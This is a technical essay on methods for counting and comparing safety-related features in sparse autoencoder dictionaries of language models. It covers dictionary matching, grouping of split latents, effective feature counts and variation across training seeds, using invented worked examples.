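Matching dictionaries by width and matching them by reconstruction loss would often give the same result if SAEs fitted every model equally well. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tested this on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, up to GPT-4 itself. With $k$ fixed at 32, SAEs for larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. The paper charts these results but doesn't give an exponent for each model, so it provides no general conversion between model size and dictionary size. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) repeats the finding and concludes that dictionaries must grow with the subject model, but gives no conversion either.

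A hypothetical example shows why matching the dictionaries of two models is difficult. Suppose an SAE with $N$ latents leaves a fraction $0.8N^{-0.14}$ of the variance unexplained for model A and $0.8N^{-0.12}$ for the larger model B.

| Width of A's SAE | A's error | B's error at equal width | Width B needs for equal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.250 | 0.295 | 16,384 |
| 16,384 | 0.206 | 0.250 | About 82,600 |
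| 65,536 | 0.169 | 0.211 | About 416,000 |

At a width of 16,384, B's SAE leaves 25% of the variance unexplained, compared with 20.6% for A's. B's SAE might therefore miss safety concepts that B represents, so using equal widths could make B's count too low. Matching the error requires five times as many latents for B, which could make its count too high because its concepts can split into more latents. This conflict gets worse at lower target errors, where B needs more than six times as many latents.

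Matching by error is also very sensitive to small measurement errors. If the estimate of A's error is 5% too low, the calculated width for B rises by about half. Under the real law for GPT-4 with $k = 32$, about 20% of the variance remains unexplained however wide the SAE becomes, perhaps partly because the activations contain unstructured noise. If B's error levelled off at 0.21, no dictionary would match A's error of 0.206.

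### When the two rules bracket the answer

Suppose model A has 40 safety latents at a width of 16,384. If model B has 34 when the dictionaries are matched by width and 95 when they are matched by error, which model has more depends on the matching rule, and we can't draw a conclusion. If B instead has 55 and 140, it has more under both rules. That is stronger evidence of a difference, but the size of the difference is still unclear.

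It is tempting to treat B's two counts as lower and upper limits on a fair count. This works if B's count rises steadily between the two widths, and if the width at which B's dictionary is as detailed as A's lies somewhere between 16,384 and 82,600. Either assumption can fail:

- B might represent no more concepts than A but have noisier activations. A fair width could then be 16,384 or less, and the higher error would reflect noise rather than missing concepts.
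- A few common concepts might account for most of B's variance. The SAE could then match A's error before it had latents for B's rarer concepts, so a fair width could be greater than 82,600.
- The count might rise and then fall if the counting rule rejects latents after they split.

Adding an SAE for B with about 40,000 latents would help check for a peak between the two counts, but it wouldn't show which width is fair.

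### Comparing curves instead of single dictionaries

A better approach is to use SAEs of several widths for each model, with the same L0 and training method, and plot the number of safety latents against width and against reconstruction loss. The table continues the invented example.

| Width | A: variance unexplained | A: safety latents | B: variance unexplained | B: safety latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
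| 4,096 | 25.0% | 22 | 29.5% | 12 |
| 16,384 | 20.6% | 40 | 25.0% | 22 |
| 65,536 | 16.9% | 70 | 21.1% | 37 |
| 262,144 | 13.9% | 120 | 17.9% | 60 |

Model A has almost twice as many safety latents as model B at every width, but the two curves nearly coincide when the counts are plotted against error, the share of variance left unexplained. Both models have 22 safety latents at an error of 25.0%, and A's curve passes through about 37 at B's error of 21.1%. The difference at equal width could therefore come entirely from how well the SAEs fit the models.

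The evidence for a difference would be much stronger if B's curve were above A's in both plots, across all the widths and errors the models share. The analyst should compare the curves only within that shared range. In the table, the shared errors run from 17.9% to 25.0% unexplained, so A's count of 120 has no counterpart for B. A small gap between the curves may mean little, because repeated training runs also produce different dictionaries. Identical settings do not ensure that concepts split equally often in both models, despite claims that such settings make relative counts valid.

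To draw these curves, the analyst would need to apply one counting rule to at least three or four dictionaries per model. Researchers have published curves of error against width for several subject models, but none seem to have published curves of the number of safety features against error for two models. The method is therefore a proposal, though each step uses existing techniques.

### Choosing a width by description length

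Instead of setting the width by hand, an analyst could choose it separately for each model. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose doing this with description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the SAE's account of an activation. For each active latent, the account must give its identity and its value. With $b$ bits for each value and $N$ latents in the dictionary, the total is at most about

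$$L_0(b + \log_2 N)$$

Describing one token's activation with a public GPT-2 SAE takes 1,405 bits, given 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the sparse extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one latent would be active at a time, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because they multiply the bits for the latent's index by the bits for its value instead of adding them. The SAE has the shortest description under either calculation, although it explains only 93% of the variance and the alternatives lose nothing.

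To choose a dictionary, they suggest the following steps:

1. Set the largest acceptable reconstruction or prediction loss.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and values of L0 that meet this limit.
3. Reduce the precision of the latent values until the loss would exceed the limit.
4. Calculate each SAE's description length from how often its latents take each value.
5. Choose the SAE with the shortest description.

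In the invented example below, all four SAEs have the same error and use 7 bits per value.

| Width | L0 | Bits per active latent | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 90 | 21 | 1,890 |
| 65,536 | 65 | 23 | 1,495 |
| 262,144 | 60 | 25 | 1,500 |
| 1,048,576 | 58 | 27 | 1,566 |

The rule selects the SAE with 65,536 latents. Moving to it from 16,384 latents adds two bits per active latent, so the larger dictionary is worthwhile only if L0 falls by at least 9%. The SAE with 262,144 latents needs only five more bits in total than the selected one. A small change in the data could lead the rule to select it instead, and its count of safety features might be much higher. An analyst should therefore report counts for every width with a description length close to the minimum.

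#### Splitting and absorption

Unlike sparsity alone, description length gives a reason to limit splitting. Suppose a model represents "weapons" and "fiction", each on 10% of tokens. An SAE could use one latent for each, or it could use three latents, for weapons alone, fiction alone and both together. Using three always lowers L0.

We can compare the options by adding up the entropy of their latents, where a latent's entropy is the average number of bits needed to record whether it is active. If weapons and fiction are independent, they appear together on 1% of tokens. Two latents then take about 0.938 bits per token and three take 0.954, so splitting takes more bits. If they appear together on 5% of tokens, three latents take only 0.859 bits and splitting is better. The result depends on the text, so we need to use the same sample for both models.

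The rule doesn't prevent absorption, however. With the frequencies from the earlier example (25% for the general concept and 5% for the specific one), separate latents would need about 1.098 bits per token, while absorption lowers this to 1.008. A description that includes the specific concept only when the general one is present needs 0.992. An ordinary SAE can't use this shorter description, so Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest new SAE designs that arrange latents in trees.

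The selection method was tested only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At equal reconstruction loss, narrow SAEs with a high L0 found small fragments of digits, and wide SAEs with a low L0 found nearly complete digits. The SAE with the shortest description found longer strokes that could appear in several digits. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method would find the right level of detail for refusal or deception. The analyst still has to set the acceptable error, so the problems with matching models by error remain.

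### Public dictionaries for matched comparisons

Training SAEs of several widths for two large models takes a lot of compute, but public collections already allow some useful comparisons. *Gemma Scope* has SAEs of seven widths, from 16,384 to about 1 million latents, for layer 12 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. These layers are at almost the same relative depth (46% and 48%).

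| Comparison | Available widths | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Seven, from 16,384 to about 1 million | 12 of 26; 20 of 42 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | 131,072 | 12 of 26; 20 of 42; 22 of 46 |
| Gemma 2 9B before and after instruction tuning | 16,384 and 131,072 | 9, 20 and 31 of 42 |

The pair with seven widths is the best of these for comparing curves. At each width, the SAEs for both models trained on the same number of tokens. That number rises with width, from 4 billion for the smallest SAEs to 8 billion for the next five widths and 16 billion for the largest. If the GPT-4 result on training time applied here, an SAE with 524,288 latents would need about six times as much text as one with 32,768 to be equally well trained, but both got 8 billion tokens. The widest SAEs in that middle group might therefore have too few safety latents because they were undertrained.

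A model has the same number of layers and the same activation size before and after instruction tuning, so an analyst comparing the two versions doesn't have to choose between matching dictionary width and matching the ratio of width to activation size. The reconstruction loss may still differ, so the analyst needs to measure it for both versions on the same text. That text should include chat conversations, because refusal may be much rarer in ordinary documents.

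*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Google's model card for *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists versions for both pretrained and instruction-tuned models, with SAEs for three places in each layer. At some layers, an analyst can choose SAEs with about 16,000, 65,000 or 262,000 latents. The five model sizes should show whether the number of safety features changes steadily as models grow, although three dictionary widths give a coarser curve than seven.

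Google trained the newer SAEs with a version of the Matryoshka method, which can reduce absorption. Comparing Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 using the two collections would therefore mix differences between the models with differences in SAE training. The same problem arises with Llama Scope, which provides SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. To compare Gemma and Llama fairly, an analyst would probably need to train new SAEs for both, using the same code, text and range of widths.

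## Counting families of features instead of single features

Even when two dictionaries are matched, a concept can have five latents in one model and two in the other. An analyst can sort the safety latents into feature families, groups of latents that count as versions of one concept, and count the families instead of the latents. Researchers have built such groups in several ways, mostly to study splitting, but none seem to have published a comparison of safety families in two language models.

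### Linking latents with similar directions

The simplest procedure uses only the latents' decoder directions:

1. Take the latents that passed the counting rule.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of directions.
3. Link each pair whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold.
4. Count the connected groups. A latent without links is a family of one.

Leask and colleagues linked latents in a smaller SAE to latents in a larger one for the same model to decide which latents to swap in their stitching test. They called the connected groups latent families. Counting families within one dictionary adapts their method. The analyst has to group each model's latents separately, because a direction in one model's activations has no meaning in another's.

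The swaps partly test these families. If the linked groups in the two SAEs carry the same information, swapping them should barely change the quality of the reconstruction. According to the main text, the swaps improved reconstruction on average, but according to an appendix, they generally increased the error. A few large improvements could explain both statements, but the typical family may not be an exact replacement for its counterpart.

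In an invented example, model A has 60 safety latents and the larger model B has 110.

| Grouping | Model A | Model B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 latents | 110 latents | 1.83 |
| Strict threshold (0.7) | 21 families | 24 families | 1.14 |
| Loose threshold (0.4) | 12 families | 12 families | 1.00 |

At the strict threshold, most of the gap disappears because B has more latents per family (4.6 on average, compared with 2.9 for A). At the loose threshold, the gap disappears completely, with 12 families in each model. However, a loose enough threshold would put all the latents in each model into one family, so the counts have to converge eventually. The equal counts are therefore weak evidence that the models are equal. The two sets of families may also cover different concepts, since A could have a family for blackmail where B has one for flattery.

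### Chains and latents with several parents

Connected groups can contain latents that have little in common. Suppose three latents respond to bomb-making, weapons of war and military history, and their directions lie in one plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. Neighbouring directions have a similarity of 0.77, so a threshold of 0.7 puts all three in one group, even though the first and last have a similarity of only 0.17. This effect, called chaining, can add harmless topics to a harm family.

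Chaining also means that the number of families can fall as a dictionary grows. If a smaller SAE lacks the latent for weapons of war, the other two latents form separate families. A larger SAE that includes it links all three into one family. An analyst could prevent this by requiring every pair of latents in a family to be similar, but the result can then depend on the order in which the procedure adds latents. In this example, the weapons-of-war latent could join either of the other two.

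Latents that combine concepts cause a different problem. In the earlier example with four harm topics and three ways of asking, if each of the 12 combined latents is an equal mix of a topic direction and a way-of-asking direction, and all seven directions are perpendicular, then two latents that share a topic or a way of asking have a similarity of 0.5, and pairs that share neither have a similarity of zero. Grouping them by similarity gives 12 families if the threshold is above 0.5 and one family if it is below, so no threshold gives four families to match the four harm topics.

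Requiring every pair to be similar could produce four families, one for each topic, or three, one for each way of asking. The similarities give no reason to prefer either grouping. To get four families, the analyst has to break the combinations into parts or decide in advance to group by topic.

Small changes in the threshold can also have large effects when the procedure links two dictionaries. Each combined latent has a similarity of about 0.71 to both its topic latent and its way-of-asking latent in the smaller SAE, so all 19 latents in the two dictionaries form one family at a threshold of 0.70, but none are linked at 0.72.

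### Why thresholds don't transfer between models

A threshold that works for one model can be wrong for another. Leask and colleagues needed 0.7 for GPT-2 Small but only 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. Applying 0.7 to Gemma would treat many overlapping latents as separate, and applying 0.4 to GPT-2 would merge latents that carry different information.

Part of the difference could come from the number of dimensions in the activations. Random directions overlap less when there are more dimensions, and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 compared with 768 for GPT-2 Small. But this effect is small. A random direction would have a best match of about 0.11 among the 768 latents of the smallest GPT-2 SAE, and about 0.08 among the 16,384 latents of the Gemma one. The SAEs also differed in width, design and training data, and the study doesn't separate these causes. Even two dictionaries for the same model might therefore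 need different thresholds.

An analyst could set the threshold for each model by repeating the stitching test on two of its dictionaries. This would base every threshold on the same test, but that test measures whether a latent adds information, not whether two latents belong to the same concept. An analyst could also take everyday concepts with an obvious grouping, such as weekdays and countries, and find the threshold that best recovers those groups in each model. Nobody seems to have tested either method on safety latents. Until someone does, it is best to report the number of families over a range of thresholds, as in the table above, and to treat a difference that appears at only one threshold as unproven.

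### Linking latents by their activity

An analyst can compare when two latents fire instead of comparing their directions. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between their values across a sample of tokens, but it gives a low score when a broad latent is paired with a narrower version of it. Suppose a refusal latent has a value of 1 on 100 tokens, and a latent for refusals about weapons has a value of 1 on 20 of them. Their similarity is 0.45, even though the narrow latent never fires without the broad one.

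Masked cosine similarity corrects for this. It compares the two latents only on tokens where the first is active, then only on tokens where the second is active, and keeps the higher score. In the example, the score rises to 1. Bricken and colleagues used this measure to connect latents in dictionaries of different sizes, with a threshold of about 0.4. However, a latent that fires on almost every token at a fairly steady value will score highly against many unrelated narrow latents.

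Measuring similarity by activity and by direction often gives similar results for close matches. In Leask and colleagues' smallest pair of GPT-2 dictionaries, one measure explained 87% of the variation in the other among pairs of latents with a directional similarity above 0.5. They chose direction because it takes less computation and reflects what a latent adds to the reconstruction. However, their threshold for Gemma was below 0.5, and they don't report the agreement there.

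The two measures differ most when a concept has split completely. Five refusal latents that each cover a separate topic never fire together, so their activity doesn't link them. They may still have similar directions, since they all add refusal to the reconstruction. An analyst who uses activity therefore needs a broad latent, in the same dictionary or a smaller one, to connect them.

#### Building families from joint activation

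*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses joint activation to find families with a broad "parent" and several narrower "children" in one dictionary. Its procedure has six steps:

1. Keep only latents whose automatic labels predict their activity well, with an F1 score and a correlation of at least 0.8.
2. For each pair, count the texts on which both latents fire, and divide by the number on which one of them fires.
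3. Discard links below 0.1.
4. Keep the strongest links that connect the latents without forming a loop, a structure known as a maximum spanning tree.
5. Point each link from the more frequent latent to the less frequent one, and read off a family below each latent that has no parent.
6. Remove the parents and repeat, for three rounds in total, then merge duplicates. Two families count as duplicates if the latents they share make up more than 60% of their combined membership.

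The second step can give different answers depending on which latent's total is used as the divisor. Suppose a refusal latent fires on 1,000 texts, a weapons latent fires on 100, and both fire on 90 of the same texts. Dividing 90 by the weapons latent's total gives a score of 0.90, while dividing it by the refusal latent's total gives 0.09. Only the 0.90 score passes the threshold. Anyone comparing two models should use the same divisor for both.

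The researchers tested the method on SAEs for embeddings of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. GPT-4o wrote a description of each family and used it to predict which abstracts would activate the family. Median F1 scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.86, so the descriptions were informative. The table gives other results for SAEs of three sizes, which also differed in the number of active latents.

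| Abstracts | Latents (active) | Joint firing with parent, relative to other children | Joint firing within families, relative to outside | Latents in clean families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 3,072 (16) | 11.0 | 5.1 | 36% |
| Astronomy | 6,144 (32) | 11.8 | 4.7 | 31% |
| Astronomy | 9,216 (64) | 6.9 | 2.0 | 24% |
| Computer science | 3,072 (16) | 2.4 | 8.4 | 23% |
| Computer science | 6,144 (32) | 3.5 | 7.3 | 30% |
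| Computer science | 9,216 (64) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 41% |

Latents in the same family fired together more often than latents in different families, but the pattern was weakest in the largest SAEs. Clean families, whose descriptions predicted their activity well, never included more than 41% of the latents. That share fell with dictionary size for astronomy and rose for computer science, so there is no standard correction for the latents outside clean families.

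The number of families can depend heavily on how the analyst treats latents that belong to no family. For example, if 36 of 100 safety latents form six families of six, the analyst would count six families after dropping the other 64 latents, or 70 after treating each of them as its own family. Families can also overlap because the procedure looks for new ones in each round, so one latent may be counted more than once.

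An embedding has one set of active latents per abstract, but a language model has one per token, so an analyst applying the method to a language model would also have to decide whether two latents fire together when they share a token or only a prompt. Absorption is a more serious obstacle. If a weapons latent fires in place of a refusal latent on some inputs, the two fire together less often, which weakens the link that the method relies on. Joint activation can also link latents for different concepts, such as weapons and anger, that often occur in the same text.

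### Tracing latents to a smaller dictionary

An analyst who has a smaller dictionary for the same model can treat each latent in it as a family. Each latent in the larger dictionary then joins the family of its parent, which in the simplest version is the smaller dictionary's latent with the most similar direction. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses this version to study splitting. Every latent gets a parent this way, even if it represents a concept that the smaller dictionary lacks, so a latent for blackmail might end up in a family for letters.

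Bussmann and colleagues use a threshold instead. To decide whether a broad latent is the parent of a narrower one, they measure how similar the two latents' values are on tokens where the narrower one is active. They multiply this similarity by the narrower latent's maximum value and divide it by the broad latent's maximum, to give less weight to latents that barely fire. They link the two latents only if the resulting score is above 0.6. If several parents qualify, they link the narrower latent only to the best match.

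A count based on this method would include each parent with safety-related children and each safety latent with no parent. In the earlier deception example, perfect tracing would group 30 of the larger SAE's 40 latents into 15 families of two and find no parent for the other 10, for a total of 25 concepts.

Tracing is less reliable in practice. If a latent combines two concepts equally, assigning it to one parent is arbitrary, and the family count omits its connection to the other. Bussmann and colleagues developed the method for an interactive display and caution that its trees don't represent the full structure. They didn't measure how often it finds the right parent. The number of families also depends on the width of the smaller dictionary, so comparing two models requires matching the widths of their smaller dictionaries as well as their larger ones.

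### Training coarse and fine levels together

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, build the coarse level into the training. The latents have a fixed order, and training requires the first $m$ of them to reconstruct the activations without help from the rest, for several values of $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Bussmann and colleagues used five levels for Gemma 2 2B, with 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. They limited the number of active latents with BatchTopK and included a term to revive dead latents, which the formula leaves out.

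This discourages absorption. If the general latent for words starting with S is in the first level and the latent for "short" is in the last, the first level has to reconstruct "short" without the specific latent, so the general latent needs to fire on it too.

In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact and also had separate ones for "Lily" and "Sue".

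The results for Gemma 2 2B are similar. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the absorption rate for first letters was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. A count of first-letter features would therefore be about 26 for the Matryoshka SAE and 78 for the BatchTopK SAE, even with the same model, width and L0. Meta-SAEs also explained less of the variance in the Matryoshka latents' directions (42% compared with 55%, in SAEs with 36,864 latents), which suggests that fewer of those latents were combinations.

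The nested training took about 50% longer and lowered the variance explained from 72% to 70%. It also didn't help on a model trained only on chess games, where Matryoshka SAEs represented the known features of the board about as well as other designs at low L0 and somewhat worse at high L0.

#### Counting at a coarse level

With a Matryoshka SAE, an analyst could count safety latents among only the first few thousand latents and ignore the finer levels. This works for common concepts but is risky for safety concepts, because the early latents are trained to reconstruct as much of the activations as possible and so tend to represent things that occur often. If the frequency rule from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries held here, a level with 2,048 latents would mostly cover concepts that occur at least once in 2,000 tokens. Refusal might be that common in chat transcripts but probably not in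 ordinary web text, and blackmail almost certainly isn't.

The coarse level also has the problems of any small dictionary. Its latents may mix related concepts through hedging, and 2,048 latents describe a model more coarsely when it represents more concepts. It would be safer to find the safety latents at every level and then trace those in later levels to parents in earlier ones, as with two separate dictionaries.

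Another way to get a smaller dictionary is to prune an ordinary one. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) did this by keeping the latents with the highest average squared activation. They compared pruning with nested training on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. The nested SAEs reconstructed the activations better, but the pruned SAEs had more interpretable latents. Bussmann and colleagues found nested latents about as interpretable as those of a standard BatchTopK SAE. The two studies used different layers, numbers of levels and amounts of training text (50 million tokens compared with 500 million), any of which may explain the disagreement.

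A more basic weakness of pruning for counting is that it doesn't group related latents. If "refusal" has split into five latents, pruning lowers the total by removing the least active ones, but it leaves the rest separate. Rare safety concepts are likely to be among the first removed.

### When grouping hides a real difference

Grouping can also remove a difference that the analyst wants to find. In the invented comparison, suppose B's three extra families at the strict threshold all concern fraud. B has separate families for phishing, fake invoices, romance scams and investment scams, while A has a single fraud family. The loose threshold merges B's four into one, and both models end up with 12 families. The merge is a correction if A also distinguishes the four kinds of fraud, and a mistake if it doesn't.

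The dictionaries alone can't show whether A distinguishes the four kinds of fraud, because A may represent the distinction even if its dictionary has no separate latents for it. The analyst can instead train a linear probe on each model's activations to tell the four kinds apart, using the same new sentences for both. If the probes do equally well, the difference in families probably comes from the dictionaries. If A's probe does much worse, B represents a distinction that A lacks or represents less clearly, and the loose threshold has hidden it. The analyst can also check whether changing the activations along the probe's direction changes the model's answers, since a probe may find information that the model doesn't use.

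Even if only B distinguishes the four kinds of fraud, it is reasonable to merge them when testing whether a model represents fraud at all. But merging them would hide the differences needed to measure how finely the model distinguishes harmful requests.

### The effective number of features

Instead of grouping latents, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* weights them by how much the dictionary uses them. It first calculates each latent's share of the total activity in a sample:

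$$p_i = \frac{\text{sum of latent } i\text{'s values}}{\text{sum of all latents' values}}$$

The effective number of features is then the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

$F$ is 10 if 10 latents are equally active, and close to 1 if one latent accounts for nearly all the activity. Ecologists use the same formula to count species, so a forest with one dominant tree species and nine rare ones counts as less diverse than one with ten common species. The study divides $F$ by the number of neurons to measure superposition.

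In one part of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 of the SAE's 32,768 latents were active, but the effective number was 5,600. A caption in the same paper gives 10,000 for what seems to be the same layer, without explaining the difference.

#### Tests on small networks

The researchers first tested the measure on 100 tiny networks that each had to pass 20 known features through five neurons. The features were rarer in some networks than in others, which changed how many a network packed into its neurons. They calculated a reference value from each network's weights and then estimated it from an SAE with 40 latents. The correlation between the two was 0.94, so the measure ranked these networks well. It was less accurate for some very large dictionaries, which the researchers attribute to feature splitting.

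The earlier test, in which the count levelled off only under a strong enough sparsity penalty, used a parity task. The network received 12 bits in three groups of four, along with a signal selecting one group, and had to output whether that group contained an odd number of ones. The researchers attribute the count's continued growth at a penalty of 0.01 to feature splitting.

#### Weighting doesn't undo splitting

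An invented example with three latents shows why the measure still depends on the dictionary.

| Dictionary | Shares of activity | Plain count | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 | 2.80 |
| Largest latent split in half | 0.25, 0.25, 0.3, 0.2 | 4 | 3.96 |
| The two halves grouped first | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 | 2.80 |

Splitting a latent with share $p$ into $m$ equal parts multiplies the effective number by $m^p$. Here $p = 0.5$ and $m = 2$, so the factor is $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41. If every latent splits in two, the effective number doubles, as does the plain count. Grouping the halves before calculating the shares restores the original value, so the weighting can supplement grouping but not replace it.

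Weighting reduces the effect of rarely used latents. Peter and Søgaard found that latents' firing frequencies roughly follow a power law, with exponents between 1.0 and 1.2 in the middle of the range and a sharper drop among the rarest. If shares of activity followed an exact power law with an exponent of 1, quadrupling the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536 would still more than double the effective number, from about 1,000 to about 2,300.

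Giving rare latents little weight has drawbacks as well as benefits for counting safety features. Adding a latent for a rare kind of deception, with 1% of the activity, would raise the effective number in the example from 2.80 to only 2.93, even if that latent mattered more than any other. If the analyst calculates shares over the whole dictionary, the safety latents may barely affect the result. When they account for 0.1% of all activity, splitting each one in half raises the effective number by less than 0.1%. It makes more sense to calculate the shares among safety families only.

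The effective number of families depends heavily on the sample of text. Suppose three families, for weapons, fraud and self-harm, have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on a varied set of harmful requests. On a set dominated by weapons, the shares might be 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the effective number would fall from 2.80 to 1.48 even though the model and its dictionary had not changed. Both models in a comparison therefore need to process the same text.

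The researchers acknowledge that splitting inflates their measure. They tried to identify split latents from patterns of joint activation, but their method could never find more features than the network has neurons, which ruled out superposition. They suggest clustering latents that always fire together and counting only those that separate as the dictionary grows. Clustering might catch redundant copies of a latent, but it could miss latents that split a concept by topic, because these rarely fire together.

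#### Do identical settings make relative counts valid?

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* concedes that the absolute numbers depend on the dictionary, but claims that relative differences are meaningful when the SAEs have identical settings. If this held for models of different sizes, an analyst could compare two models by matching only the SAE settings, but there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

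First, "identical" could mean the same width or the same ratio of width to layer size. The study used a fixed width in one experiment and dictionaries four times as wide as the layer in others. A hypothetical example shows that neither choice guarantees a fair comparison. Model A represents 1,000 concepts and the larger model B represents 4,000, and both include the same 20 safety concepts. For simplicity, each dictionary divides its latents evenly among the concepts, and all safety latents are equally active.

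| Setting | A: alive latents | A: effective number for safety | B: alive latents | B: effective number for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same width | 8,000 | 160 | 8,000 | 40 |
| Same ratio (B's layer is twice as large) | 8,000 | 160 | 16,000 | 80 |

Model A seems to have two or four times as many safety features as the other model, depending on the setting, although both have the same ones. Its dictionary has more latents for each concept, so it splits concepts more finely. Perfect grouping would give 20 families for each model in either setting.

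The same sparsity penalty weight can also affect the two models' SAEs differently. Reconstruction error grows with the square of the activations' size, but the penalty grows only in proportion to their size. If B's activations are ten times as large as A's, a penalty weight of 0.1 affects B's SAE as a weight of 0.01 would affect A's. In the parity test, the count levelled off with one of those weights and kept growing with the other. Scaling both models' activations to the same average size would remove this problem but not the difference in splitting.

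The study's own comparisons mostly avoid these problems because they involve networks of the same size. For example, adversarial training, which exposes a network to inputs designed to fool it, doubled the effective number in some networks and cut it by up to 60% in others. These networks varied in width, but the researchers compared each one with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. The closest equivalent for language models is to compare one model before and after safety training, using the same layer, dictionary width and text. Even then, the researchers warn that different initializations of the SAE can give different counts for the same network.

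## Testing whether a difference is larger than the dictionaries produce

One model may still have more safety features than the other after an analyst has matched the dictionaries, fixed a counting rule and grouped the split latents. Before attributing the gap to the models, the analyst should do four checks in order: retrain the SAEs with new random seeds, vary their width and L0, repeat the count on a model with random weights, and count features for some concepts unrelated to safety.

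In an invented example, five SAEs for model A, each with 16,384 latents, give 38, 44, 41, 50 and 42 safety latents. Five SAEs of the same width for model B give 52, 47, 60, 49 and 57.

### Retraining with different seeds

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They matched the latents of one SAE one-to-one with those of another, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

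Two SAEs trained from different random seeds on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their 32,768 latents. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents have clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The latent matched to it in the other SAE fired on fragments in the middle of words. A single SAE can therefore lack a meaningful latent that another run would have learned.

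Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent in one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. This is higher than the overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. The shares depend on the model and the SAE:

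| Subject model and SAE | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, TopK, 16,384 latents, L0 of 32 | 62% | 5% |
| GPT-2, TopK, 16,384 latents, L0 of 80 | 50% | 12% |
| GPT-2, ReLU, 16,384 latents, L0 of 62 | 81% | 0.3% |
| Pythia-160M, TopK, 16,384 latents | 51% | 6% |
| Pythia-160M, TopK, 65,536 latents | 32% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, TopK, 16,384 latents | 56% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, TopK, 65,536 latents | 48% | 2% |

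The ReLU SAE is much more stable but explains less of the variance (83%, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with a similar L0). Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B differ greatly at the larger width, so an analyst should measure the seed's effect separately for each model. Longer training reduced the unstable share in the GPT-2 experiments, but the share levelled off at about 8% even with 10 billion training tokens.

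#### The total can be steadier than its members

A count can be reliable even when overlap between SAEs is low. Suppose 20 safety concepts get a latent in every run, and another 46 each have an independent 50% chance of getting one. The average count is $20 + 23 = 43$, with a standard deviation of about 3.4. Two runs would share about 31 or 32 of their safety latents, even though their totals would usually be close. The analyst therefore needs to know how much the counts vary between runs, which the published overlap figures don't show.

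Safety latents may also be more stable than average. In the GPT-2 SAEs, 39% of labels for unstable latents mentioned a "substring", compared with 11% for stable ones, whose labels more often described phrases or broader groups of meanings. Removing unstable latents also damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents. But the unstable latents fired less often, as latents for rare kinds of deception would, and the study doesn't report results for safety latents separately.

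A count that selects latents by their effect on behaviour needs a stricter comparison between seeds. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of the image model DINOv2, recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have similar directions and how many pass a test of their effect on the model's output. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee the same features.

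Public SAEs may not be enough for this check. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. An analyst using that collection would have to train more SAEs to find out how much the counts vary from seed to seed.

#### Is the gap in the example larger than seed noise?

Model A has a mean of 43 safety latents and model B has a mean of 53. The variances of their counts are 20 and 29.5, so the standard error of the difference is

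$$\sqrt{\frac{20}{5} + \frac{29.5}{5}} \approx 3.1$$

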